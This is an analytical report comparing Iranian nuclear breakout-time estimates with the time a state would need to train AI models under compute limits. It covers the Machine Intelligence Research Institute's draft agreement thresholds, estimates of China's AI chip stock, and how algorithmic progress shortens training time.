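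CSIS estimated breakout time and, unlike Iran Watch, included the time to install centrifuges. If Iran kept its whole stock and had thousands of centrifuges stored elsewhere, it would need about six weeks to install nine cascades of IR-6s, then five to ten days to enrich enough for one weapon. Installation would take 80% to 90% of the total, which CSIS rounds to one to three months. On Iran Watch's assumptions, a plant of that size (1,566 machines) would need about six days for the enrichment, which agrees well with CSIS's estimate.

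For the case in which Iran lost its 20% and 60% uranium, CSIS estimates at least six to twelve months. It allows six months to a year to rebuild enrichment capacity, 10 to 12 weeks to install 15 to 20 cascades, and one to two months to enrich. Done one after another, these steps would take nine to 17 months, so either some of them overlap or the overall estimate is too short. The assumed production rate of 75 to 100 centrifuges a month is also far too low to fill 15 cascades in a year, so the scenario works only if Iran has the thousands of undeclared machines that CSIS again assumes.

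US intelligence estimated the time Iran would need both to produce the uranium and to build a bomb. Before June 2025 it put this at around three to six months, and afterwards at about nine months to a year, according to the sources Slattery and colleagues interviewed. The six-month increase fits the leaked assessment of a months-long setback quite well, and it is compatible with severe damage to the plants.

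| Source and date | Result | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency, June 2025 (leaked) | Setback of months | Early judgment of damage to the program |
| CSIS, 2025 | 1–3 months with the stock, at least 6–12 without the 20% and 60% uranium | Breakout time, including installation |
| Iran Watch, 2025 | 15 days to 4.2 years | Enrichment for five weapons in a finished plant |
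| Institute for Science and International Security, September 2025 | "No identifiable route" | Output of the three bombed plants |
| US intelligence, after June 2025 and again in May 2026 | 9 months to 1 year | Time to a built weapon |

None of the official statements in this table gives a new breakout time to compare with the "probably less than one week" of May 2025. The estimate of nine months to a year is not comparable because it includes weaponization and the sources did not say how much of that time was for enrichment.

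The US estimate had not changed by May 2026, after two more months of war. American attacks had mostly targeted conventional forces, although Israel had hit several nuclear facilities. Eric Brewer, who once led US intelligence assessments of Iran's program, told Reuters that as far as anyone knew, Iran still had all of its nuclear material, probably too deep underground for American bombs to reach. His explanation fits the arithmetic above, in which access to the 60% uranium matters most.

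Other effects of the attacks are harder to express as a delay. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has argued that Iran's weaker air defenses reduce the threat because Iran could no longer protect its nuclear sites during a rush to a bomb. Weaker defenses don't lengthen any step of the calculation, but they could make an attempt more likely to fail. Albright told Reuters that Israel's killing of nuclear scientists had added significant uncertainty about whether an Iranian bomb would work as intended.

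## Sixteen AI chips: two years of training or two thousand

For AI, the breakout calculation is a single division. The time to train a model is

$$t = \frac{C}{N \times s \times u}$$

Here $C$ is the number of FLOP the training run requires, $N$ is the number of chips, $s$ is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and $u$ is utilization, the share of that peak speed the run achieves. For a language model, $C$ is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (short pieces of text) it trains on.

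The manufacturer publishes the peak speed, but utilization depends on the run. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and some of them fail. Analysts estimate utilization from published training runs by turning the formula around:

$$u = \frac{C}{N \times s \times t}$$

In a made-up example, a developer reports that it trained a model for 60 days on 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and the model's size and data imply $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. At full speed the chips could have done $5.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in that time, so utilization was 39%. Analysts similarly worked out the output of Iran's IR-1 centrifuges from production records. The method works only if the developer discloses enough about its run, and Scher and colleagues note that confident estimates of training compute exist for only some models.

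### Reproducing the two answers

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published their draft agreement in November 2025. The draft bans training new models above $10^{24}$ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP. Any group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility, but smaller groups can stay unmonitored. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

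The institute says that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach the limit. This assumes 50% utilization, which Scher and colleagues call "realistic but optimistic", and arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with the less precise 8-bit ones. So

$$16 \times 1.978 \times 10^{15} \times 0.5 = 1.582 \times 10^{16} \text{ FLOP per second}$$

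$$\frac{10^{24}}{1.582 \times 10^{16}} = 6.32 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds} \approx 731 \text{ days}$$

A reader of the proposal thought the 16-chip cap was too low and calculated that the same chips would need 1,981 years. The reader also assumed 50% utilization, but used the 16-bit speed, rounded to $10^{15}$, and took the largest known training run as the target:

$$\frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{16 \times 10^{15} \times 0.5} = 6.25 \times 10^{10} \text{ seconds} \approx 1{,}981 \text{ years}$$

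Both calculations are correct. Their targets differ by a factor of 500, and the choice of number format adds a factor of 2, which together explain the thousandfold gap. On a logarithmic scale, the target accounts for 90% of that gap. Utilization matters far less than the target, since a drop from 50% to 30% would only lengthen training from two years to 3.3.

The two targets lead to different policies. The reader suggested allowing unmonitored groups of about 64 H100s. Such a group would need 50 years to match the largest training run, even if better algorithms cut the required compute tenfold. With the institute's target and number format, the same group would reach the limit in six months.

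The formula also doesn't account for whether a model fits in the chips' memory. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB in total, and another reader objected that this is too little for a frontier training run. If so, the two-thousand-year run would be impossible.

### Counting 8-bit operations

The 8-bit speed is better for a breakout estimate because a state in a hurry would use the faster format if it could train a good model that way. 8-bit training is also the quickest way to reach the limit under the draft's counting rule. The rule uses the number of operations in the training format or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so each 8-bit operation counts in full. If each counted as half, the same chips would take four years to reach $10^{24}$.

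The factor of 2 holds for the H100 but not for every chip. Vladimir Nesov, commenting in the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), wrote that Nvidia's newer Rubin chips are 4.4 times faster in 8-bit than in 16-bit arithmetic. The draft's definition of an H100-equivalent gives two measures of a chip, its 16-bit speed and its speed multiplied by the number of bits. These agree for the H100, but if Nesov is right, the second gives a count 2.2 times higher for a Rubin chip running in 8-bit. Rubin chips that count as 16 H100-equivalents by 16-bit speed could then reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in about 11 months in 8-bit, at the same utilization, so negotiators would have to specify which measure applies.

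### Why the authors chose a low limit

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says it would be better to limit what models can do than to limit training compute. But nobody knows what a model can do until after it is trained, when it may be too late to contain it. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, and inspectors can check it by monitoring chips.

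The limit is set as low as $10^{24}$ mainly because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need. Researchers have fitted "scaling laws", which predict how a model's error on text falls as its training compute grows. To use them here, someone would have to know what level of error corresponds to a dangerous ability, such as doing AI research without human help. The laws also assume fixed algorithms and data, but both are improving quickly.

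The authors had three other reasons for a lower limit. They think current frontier models may already be close to some dangerous capabilities. They expect an agreement to take one or two years to come into force, by which time a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP would produce a better model than it does now. They also think the world should be cautious when it knows so little. A higher limit would be easier to monitor, because a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of $10^{24}$ on 1,000, but they gave this less weight.

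A limit this low would have ruled out many models that people already use. According to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models exceeded it in mid-2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with published weights, took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about $5 \times 10^{24}$. A run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. The reader who calculated 1,981 years argued that today's largest runs have not caused a catastrophe, so an agreement could safely allow more than the draft does.

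The Machine Intelligence Research Institute accepts that a limit set too low would give up a great deal of value. It also calls its limit a gamble, because $10^{24}$ FLOP might be enough to train a superintelligence. Experience with existing models is evidence that $10^{24}$ is safe with the methods of 2025, but it is much weaker evidence about methods developed a few years later. Better data on chips would not settle how much margin to leave for those methods, because that depends on how much risk is acceptable.

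The 730 days are therefore the time until a state violates the agreement, which could be long before or long after it has a dangerous model. With the methods of 2025, a state that trained in secret for two years, up to the limit, would probably produce a model weaker than DeepSeek-R1, which anyone could still run under the agreement.

A state could also break the agreement much sooner by starting from an existing model. The draft treats any further training of a model made before the agreement as "post-training" and bans it above $10^{23}$ FLOP. Sixteen H100s would reach that limit in 73 days. This may be the more worrying violation, since the state would be improving a model already trained with far more compute.

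### Matching the frontier

The reader's target of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP was the estimate for xAI's Grok 4, which the research group Epoch AI still listed as the largest known training run in July 2026. The largest figure reported since then is nearly $10^{27}$ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter post that cites the New York Times. With that target, the reader's method gives almost 4,000 years.

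But a model can be among the best without using a record amount of compute. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken less than $10^{26}$ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Many had taken far less, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). California's AI safety law, SB 53, uses $10^{26}$ operations as its threshold for a frontier model, so the law could miss some very capable models. In June, Anthropic had proposed that regulators lower the threshold for large developers to $10^{25}$.

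backslashN called McCandlish's figure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require, which is the same unknown that led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to choose a low limit. He also pointed out that the statement covers only "most" of the year's models. His own guess for Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest, was $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP.

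The next table applies the formula to each of these targets at 50% utilization. The last column gives the number of H100s needed to finish training in 8.6 months, which is Epoch AI's estimate of the longest training run that makes economic sense.

| Target | FLOP | 16 H100s, 8-bit | 16 H100s, 16-bit | H100s needed for 8.6 months, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement: monitoring begins | $10^{22}$ | 7.3 days | 15 days | 1 |
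| Draft agreement: limit for post-training | $10^{23}$ | 73 days | 146 days | 5 |
| Draft agreement: limit for new models | $10^{24}$ | 2 years | 4 years | 45 |
| California's threshold | $10^{26}$ | 200 years | 400 years | 4,500 |
| Grok 4 | $5 \times 10^{26}$ | 1,000 years | 2,000 years | 22,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | About $10^{27}$ | 2,000 years | 4,000 years | 45,000 |

AI companies are also discussing limits not based on FLOP. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Pretraining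 loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A breakout estimate for a loss limit would also require working out how much compute the best available methods need to reach a given loss.

### How long developers train

Few companies would plan a training run of two years, let alone 200. Epoch AI used data on 38 large language models to estimate that training runs at the frontier have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. It expects this growth to stop at around nine months, because a longer run would give a worse result than a shorter one that started later.

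The reason is that chips and algorithms keep improving. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date and has a fixed budget. Starting later leaves less time for training, but the developer can use better chips and methods. If these together improve by a factor $g$ each year, a run of $L$ years that ends on the fixed date achieves an amount proportional to $L \times g^{-L}$, which is greatest when

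$$L = \frac{1}{\ln g}$$

Epoch AI estimates that each year algorithms improve threefold and the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.35. Multiplying these gives a $g$ of 4.05, so $L$ is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. This matches Epoch AI's median estimate, which ranges from 6.1 to 14.2 months. On current trends, frontier runs would reach that length around May 2027, although the date could fall between August 2025 and September 2029.

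This reasoning would apply less to a state under the draft agreement, which also restricts research on better algorithms and chips. If algorithms stopped improving but chips kept their current pace, the best length would be 3.3 years. If neither improved, waiting would bring no benefit. A two-year run that makes no commercial sense today could then be reasonable for a government that wanted to break the rules, so the length of past runs is a poor guide to how long a violator would keep training.

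A long run gives other countries more time to notice it. The institute says that 730 days would be "unprecedentedly long and might be detected", but that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues expect data centers with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about those with 1,000, and think that finding those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. An undeclared cluster of 100 H100s would reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in 117 days, and one of 1,000 in 12 days.

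## China's AI chip stock: how the count changes the training time

When the training-time formula is applied to a whole country, the number of chips is an estimate. China is the most studied case, and published figures for its stock at the end of 2025 range from about one million to nearly five million H100-equivalents. In spring 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up four sources of supply.

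| Source of chips | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Company filings and sales estimates |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Company reports |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | Simulation based on reported cases |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | Simulation based on known data centers |
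| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | Sum |

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* started instead from the work Chinese AI companies need their chips to do, and also arrived at 2.8 million. The two analysts worked separately, so the match is mildly encouraging. But the demand-side article says it relies more on guesswork, and both estimates are rough enough that they could match by chance.

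Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives a much lower estimate. It puts Chinese companies' holdings at the end of 2025 at a little over one million H100-equivalents, or just over 5% of the world's AI computing power. This covers only the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that the companies bought openly. ChinaTalk's figures for the same purchases add up to a similar total, about 1.16 million. Most of the gap between one million and 2.8 million comes from smuggled and rented chips, which Epoch AI left out.

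*China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025) reports an official Chinese government figure of 788 exaFLOPS (788 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second) in 16-bit arithmetic for June 2025, equivalent to about 800,000 H100s. A reader of ChinaTalk's article cited a government speech that gave a total of 1,590 exaFLOPS by the end of the year. That is equivalent to 1.6 million H100s if the figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, or 800,000 if it is for 8-bit. The reader didn't specify which.

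### Chips that China bought or made

Analysts know most about legal imports, because the sellers are public companies. Epoch AI divides Nvidia's reported revenue by estimated chip prices, then checks the result against Nvidia's statements about shipments. By ChinaTalk's count, China legally bought about two million foreign chips. Three-quarters of them were H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules. The H20 is a weak chip, so these provided less than half of the computing power.

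China may not receive all the chips that companies are permitted to export to it. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. An H200 is an H100 with more memory, so that many would also more than double ChinaTalk's total. But TIME reported that Chinese customs officials initially blocked H200 imports, and Nvidia told investors that it assumes no data center revenue from China.

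Estimates of Chinese production vary more, because analysts disagree about which component limits it. An AI chip needs logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, and fast memory to supply them with data. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions of dies a year for Huawei's Ascend AI chips if it made nothing else on its advanced lines. But *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the US think tank Institute for Progress, estimates that in 2026 China would make only enough high-bandwidth memory for 275,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips.

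Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. About half will use slower memory that China can make in large quantities, and most of the rest will depend on stockpiled or smuggled memory. Each of the newer chips is weaker than the 910C, so the 1.5 million chips amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's output.

This is well above what analysts expected a year earlier. The forecasts of Huawei's 2026 output that IFP cited in October 2025 ranged from the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s, or roughly 240,000 to 610,000 H100-equivalents at IFP's rate of five 910Cs to one B300. SemiAnalysis expected output to fall by more than half from 2025, while Bloomberg expected it to rise by two-thirds. IFP noted that these forecasts were based on models of factory capacity. Every Huawei AI chip that analysts were known to have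 taken apart contained dies from Taiwan and memory from South Korea.

Huawei's revenue forecast is hard to reconcile with the higher estimate of 1.5 million chips. The forecast reported in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* works out to $8,000 per chip, while Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for one of the two new models. Unless Huawei charges much less for the other model or keeps many chips for its own data centers, 1.5 million is too high.

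### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It describes the median as roughly a third of China's total computing power, which implies a total of about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, excluding rented chips.

The estimate of smuggled chips combines two methods. The first starts with court cases and press investigations, which allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or disappeared. Epoch AI discounts the doubtful allegations and then scales up for undetected smuggling, which gives a median of about 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China's gray market by the volume each one handles, which gives a median of about 700,000. The two medians are reasonably close given how little the methods have in common.

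The first method's result depends most on the detection rate. Epoch AI's central guess is that investigators and journalists have found a quarter of all smuggling, but it allows for anything from 10% to 80%. The estimated total is eight times larger at 10% than at 80%. Iran Watch's estimate similarly depends on an assumption about how many centrifuges Iran made without installing them.

Allegations about two companies, the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list. The evidence about Megaspeed is that it imported 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only roughly 86,000 at its sites. When the Supermicro case became public, ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000.

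Epoch AI's total is 47% higher than ChinaTalk's, although its count of physical chips is only 23% higher. The rest of the difference comes from the mix of chips, since Epoch AI assumes that about half of those smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's powerful Blackwell generation. For 2024, both analyses draw on *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Center for a New American Security, 2025), which estimates that about 140,000 chips were smuggled. ChinaTalk counted each as one H100, but about a third were probably older A100s, each worth less than a third of an H100. Epoch AI converts the same estimate to 103,000 H100-equivalents.

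*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman 2026), a more recent report for SemiAnalysis, makes the highest claim, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this to as many as 1.5 million chips. If all of them were Blackwell B200s, they would equal about 3.75 million H100s. But a large Amazon data center studied by Epoch AI has 700,000 H100-equivalents on 1.1 gigawatts, and at that ratio 1.5 gigawatts would power only about 950,000. A figure in gigawatts is therefore of little use for estimating training time without a list of chip models.

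Part of the evidence for chip smuggling into China comes from trade statistics. China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending there. Much of that gap arises because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it was shipped. Nanos and colleagues argue that many of the servers must contain AI chips because those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. These gaps are good evidence that smuggling is large, but weaker evidence of how many chips of each model arrived.

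### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies can also use chips in foreign data centers over the internet, and ChinaTalk considers this the least certain part of its total. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 were available to rent. This is an upper limit on Chinese rentals, and any plausible Chinese share is far smaller. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a US agency was still trying to map the rentals in August 2026.

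ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers could use these chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. A reader objected that these delays don't prevent training and that limits on sending Chinese user data abroad matter more. The reader is probably right, since the heavy communication in a training run is between chips in the same data center.

A better reason to leave rented chips out of a breakout estimate is that the host country or the cloud company can cut off access. Without them, ChinaTalk's total falls from 2.8 million to 1.8 million, close to the total that Epoch AI's figures imply. An estimate of what Chinese companies can do in an ordinary year should include rented chips. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's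 AI computing power.

### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

Epoch AI and ChinaTalk convert a chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. The next table compares this with two other possible measures. The specifications come from ChinaTalk, Epoch AI and *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move data in and out of its memory.

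| Chip | By 16-bit speed | By 8-bit speed | By memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | — | 0.5 | 1.2 |

For most of these chips, the choice between 16-bit and 8-bit speed makes little difference. Four-bit arithmetic changes the comparison much more, because Blackwell chips support it while the H100 and the 910C do not. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) calculated that if China could not import or smuggle any US chips, the United States would gain 21 times as much new computing power as China in 2026 with Blackwell chips rated in 8-bit arithmetic, and 49 times as much with them rated in 4-bit. IFP preferred the 8-bit figure for training because it knew of no leading company that trained large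 models in 4-bit.

Memory bandwidth matters most for inference, or running a finished model. An H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100 by speed, but ChinaTalk considers it arguably the better chip for serving users. The choice of measure also affects estimates of growth. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Speed is the more suitable measure for a training estimate, but memory also matters because reinforcement learning requires a model to generate a lot of text.

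H100-equivalents also compare chips by their specifications. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to fall further behind in practice because their software is much less mature than Nvidia's. An analyst can allow for this by assuming lower utilization, but should not also reduce the chip count for the same reason, which would repeat the mistake of the Iranian study that corrected twice for inefficient centrifuges.

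### From chips to days

Suppose a state devotes 100,000 H100-equivalents to matching Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and the run achieves 40% utilization:

$$t = \frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{100{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4} = 1.25 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds} \approx 145 \text{ days}$$

The next table changes one assumption at a time, then several at once. In the rows on national share, the 100,000 chips are assumed to be 10% of a stock of one million.

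| Assumption changed | Days |
|---|---|
| None | 145 |
| 50,000 chips | 289 |
| 200,000 chips | 72 |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 72 |
| 20% utilization | 289 |
| 50% utilization | 116 |
| 5% of the national stock | 289 |
| 25% of the national stock | 58 |
| 50,000 chips, 16-bit, 20% utilization | 579 |
| 200,000 chips, 8-bit, 50% utilization | 29 |

Changing only the chips, the format or the utilization at most doubles or halves the training time, but the two combined cases differ by a factor of 20. The 8-bit row assumes that every chip can train in that format. Some older chips in the Chinese stock handle 8-bit whole numbers but not the floating-point numbers that 8-bit training normally uses, so they would have to run at their 16-bit speed.

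Here are the published counts for China in the same formula, with 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilization.

| Count | H100-equivalents | Days with the whole stock | Days with 10% | Days with 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese official figure, June 2025 | 0.8 million | 18 | 181 | 904 |
| Epoch AI, openly bought chips only | 1.0 million | 14 | 145 | 723 |
| Epoch AI, with smuggled chips | 1.9 million | 7.6 | 76 | 381 |
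| ChinaTalk, median | 2.8 million | 5.2 | 52 | 258 |
| ChinaTalk, top of the range | 4.8 million | 3.0 | 30 | 151 |

The highest count is six times the lowest, so it cuts the training time by a factor of six. The share of the stock used in one run can change the time much more. Using every chip in the country is unrealistic, because companies need many of them to serve customers and each data center holds only a small part of the total. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 3% of ChinaTalk's median. The site would need 179 days to match Grok 4. Cottier's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) puts its capacity at 7% of that of the world's largest AI data center. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips, a claim that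 Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines.

Blablová and Rahman show that one developer can have access to far less computing power than the national total. They calculate that the Ascend chips Huawei planned to make in 2025 could in theory perform 10²⁸ FLOP a year, enough at 40% utilization for eight training runs the size of Grok 4's. They doubt that these chips could produce a leading model, because dozens of companies share them, much of the capacity goes to inference, and large Huawei clusters have had poor utilization. In a breakout, the government could order companies to pool their chips, which would end the division among companies and perhaps free the capacity used for inference. It would then have to connect chips at different sites or move them, and nobody has published an estimate of how long that would take.

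The national chip count matters only if the training target is high. At the $10^{24}$ FLOP limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, the slowest case in the table takes less than two days instead of 904, so whether China has one million chips or five million makes no practical difference. The limit's effectiveness depends on whether China can use a few hundred chips without anyone noticing.

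### A count that goes out of date

Most of these counts describe the end of 2025. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold.

China's stock has probably grown more slowly than the world's, but a rough update still shortens the estimated training time. Huawei's estimated output for 2026 adds 880,000 H100-equivalents. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious server trade in 2026, enough to buy about 500,000 more H100-equivalents at the prices in Epoch AI's smuggling cases. Adding both to ChinaTalk's median gives about 4.2 million, and the training time using 10% of the stock falls from 52 days to 34. This total doesn't include chips from other Chinese manufacturers or subtract chips that have failed, and some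 of the suspicious trade may not have been in AI chips.

Changes in China's access to rented chips could now raise or lower the total. In October 2026, ServerNews relayed a forecast that this remote access would grow from about one million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027 (*Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, 2026). The following month, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting chips to get around export controls (Haslam, *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*, 2026). If the rule ended all such access, the updated stock would fall to about 3.2 million H100-equivalents and the training time would rise to 45 days.

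Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates that strict enforcement against renting and smuggling, together with an end to H200 export licenses, would widen the US lead in computing power in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. A wider lead may not lengthen the breakout time. If the limit is a fixed number of FLOP, China's training time falls as its own stock grows, regardless of the American stock. If the target is matching the largest training runs, which have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, the time gets longer unless China's stock grows at least as fast.

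## Estimates that include AI research progress

Every training time in the last two sections assumes that a model of a given ability costs a fixed number of FLOP. But developers keep finding methods that reach the same ability with less computing, so the target falls while a violator is still working towards it. Forecasters account for this with effective compute, the FLOP a run uses multiplied by the efficiency of its methods relative to some starting date. If methods improve by a factor $a$ each year, a run of $C$ FLOP that takes place $t$ years later counts as

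$$C_{\text{eff}} = C \times a^{t}$$

and the FLOP needed for a fixed ability shrink by the same factor of $a^t$. The formula assumes that an improvement helps small and large runs equally. Some improvements work well only in large runs, and a violator with few chips would gain less from those.

The usual estimate of $a$ is about three. Aschenbrenner (2024) put algorithmic gains at half an order of magnitude a year, or 3.2-fold, and Epoch AI used a threefold gain when it calculated the longest worthwhile training run.

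By late 2026 progress seemed faster, at least at one company. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues convert into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. These figures describe progress in general, not the FLOP needed for a fixed ability. If algorithmic efficiency sped up by the same factor, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold, and METR's range would run from about fourfold to 27-fold. A tenfold yearly fall in the FLOP needed is therefore worth calculating alongside the older threefold one.

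### What falling requirements do to a two-year estimate

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's estimate of 730 days for 16 H100s can serve as the test case. Suppose a state wants a model as good as one trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP using today's methods. The time it saves by using newer methods depends on when it can start using them.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Start now, keep today's methods | Wait, then train with newer methods | Start now, keep updating the methods | Length of a run that starts two years from now |
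|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 730 days | 730 days | 730 days | 730 days |
| Threefold | 730 days | 594 days | 386 days | 81 days |
| Tenfold | 730 days | 401 days | 273 days | 7 days |

A state that starts at once and never changes its methods saves no time. If it waits $w$ years before starting, the total time is $w + 2a^{-w}$ years, which is shortest when the run lasts $1/\ln a$ years, the same length that Epoch AI's formula gives for the longest worthwhile run. With a threefold yearly fall, the state waits 262 days and trains for 332. The fourth column optimistically assumes that a developer can add every new method to a run already under way without losing any work.

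The last column matters most for a long-term agreement. If the compute needed for training falls threefold each year, a cluster that needed two years when the parties signed would need less than three months two years later. To keep the training time at two years, the parties would have to cut the permitted cluster from 16 H100s to about five after one year and about two after the second.

AI research progress doesn't change how soon 16 chips reach the draft agreement's limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP, because the limit is a number of operations, but it does make the resulting model more capable. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute as the limit allows. If training efficiency tripled every year, a run at the limit would match it after 15 months, and if efficiency grew tenfold every year, after seven months.

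### Measuring from the best permitted model

The September 2026 proposal to keep AI breakout time at two to three years or more would define that time as how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the best model anyone may legally have to a dangerous one. A model counts as dangerous if it can improve itself with no human involvement or help someone carry out a biological attack. The proposal does not use a FLOP target.

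The estimate starts from the best permitted model because developers use it to write code, improve training methods and test research ideas for the next one. Each advance therefore makes the next one quicker. On this view, getting from 80% to 100% of the way to a dangerous model takes less time than getting from 60% to 80%. A harmless model could still be too advanced to permit if a violator could use it to build a dangerous one before anyone noticed.

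The margin is wide mainly because the same feedback makes AI progress harder to predict than enrichment. The author would rather aim for three years and end up with one than aim for one year and end up with four months. The real minimum is one year, to give slow institutions time to react. The author admits that this figure is somewhat arbitrary but notes that many organizations hold their top-level meetings once a year.

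The author estimated that AI was one to two years from full self-improvement at the current pace, which was already short of the three-year target. The author therefore suggested destroying the weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. But nobody can recall models whose weights are already public, and the author put the best of those six to eight months behind the frontier. Adding that gap gives 1.5 to 2.7 years, so even if every company destroyed every closed model, the margin would fall short of three years unless the agreement also limited chips.

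The proposal includes chip limits, which it treats as interchangeable with limits on models. In its example, allowing GPT-6 with a cap of $N$ chips might give the same breakout time as allowing the weaker Fable 5.0 with a cap of $2N$. The example is illustrative and not based on a calculation. Estimating breakout time this way would require knowing how much a chip shortage slows research.

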